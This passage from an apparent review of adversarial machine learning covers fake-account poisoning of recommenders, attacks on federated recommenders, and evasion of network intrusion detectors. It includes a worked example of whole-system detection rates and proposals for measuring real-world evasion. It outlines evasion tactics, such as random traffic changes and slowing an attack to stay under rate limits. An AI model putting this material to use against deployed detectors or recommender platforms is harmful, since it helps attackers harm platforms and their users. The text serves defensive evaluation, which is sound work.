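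On Amazon book data, with fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the new attack put the product in the top 20 for 1.14% of the users evaluated. The closest rival attack reached none of them. With fake accounts at 0.05%, the new attack still reached 0.38%. On a platform with a million users, 0.05% is 500 fake accounts, compared with 10,000 at 1%. Mao and colleagues note that they didn't test the attack against a platform's complete set of checks, such as registration limits and bot detection, so it remains unclear how many accounts an attacker would have to create for 500 to survive.

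*Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies federated recommenders, in which each user's device trains on its own history and sends only model updates to the server. The attacker can't see other users' histories, so it guesses what the intended audience is like from relevant products, such as medicines for older people. The attack worked with 0.1% of users under the attacker's control. But the federated design gives this attacker access that an ordinary fake shopper doesn't have, since it receives the shared model in every training round and can send back any update.

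Yang and colleagues argue that unrealistic assumptions can also make recommenders look safer than they are, because attacks designed around full access may transfer poorly to an unknown system or be easy to spot. An attacker who plans for limited access might do better.

### An intrusion detector among other checks

In a deployed NIDS, a model's robust accuracy can differ greatly from the protection that the whole system gives. Traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the model, as Apruzzese and colleagues note. Firewalls and rate limits can stop other traffic, and an alert helps only if an analyst acts on it. In simplified form,

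$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{some check raises an alert}) \times P(\text{an analyst acts on it})$$

Suppose a model catches 95% of unaltered attacks and 40% of altered ones, signatures catch half of the attacks it misses, and analysts act on 80% of genuine alerts. The system then stops 78% of unaltered attacks and 56% of altered ones, a drop of 22 percentage points, compared with 55 for the model alone.

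Now suppose adversarial training raises the model's detection of altered attacks to 90%, but its extra false alarms leave analysts time to act on only 60% of genuine alerts. The system then stops 57% of altered attacks, a gain of one percentage point, and about 59% of unaltered ones, a loss of almost 20 points. These numbers are invented, and real checks often fail together. For example, an intruder who slows an attack down to fool the model may also stay under the rate limit. Still, the example shows why a defense needs testing inside the system that will use it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) takes this approach, measuring detection within a fixed number of alerts and counting the alerts that automated triage removes from the analysts' queue during attacks.

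### Whether laboratory tests exaggerate the danger

The main reason to think attacks work less well against deployed systems than in published tests is that attackers have limited access. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that outsiders can't normally see a network intrusion detection system's scores or even its decisions, which rules out most attacks that learn by querying. An intruder can train a substitute model or change traffic blindly, but blind changes give inconsistent results, and regular retraining can make knowledge of an old model less useful. Even where outsiders can send queries, published results may overstate how well attacks work. Some papers on image models claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on these models work less well against commercial cloud services than papers suggest.

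However, a successful evasion raises no alert, so the lack of recorded cases is to be expected whether evasion is rare or usually works. Attackers also may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could try random changes and keep the best one, which takes more attempts but can produce similar adversarial examples.

Both readings may be right about different attacks. Attackers probably use PGD less often than laboratory tests suggest, but a system that scores well against PGD can still be vulnerable to easy changes outside the norm ball, such as a missing logo or a few extra packets.

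Better data could narrow the disagreement. For intrusion detection, investigators could recover stored traffic from machines known to be compromised and run it through the detector. Comparing it with ordinary traffic from the same malware would show whether the intruder had altered it and whether the alteration affected detection. Randomly checking traffic that the detector passed as harmless would be less efficient. If one such flow in a million were a successful evasion, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Operators could also hire testers with only an outsider's access to attack the whole system, with and without a hardened model, and record the time and money spent.

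A platform could measure how much exposure its removed fake accounts had gained if it trained one copy of its recommender with those accounts and another without them. Repeating the comparison with a hardened recommender would show how much of that exposure the defense prevents. Both comparisons would leave out fake accounts that nobody has caught, so the platform would also need to plant its own test accounts and count how many go undetected.
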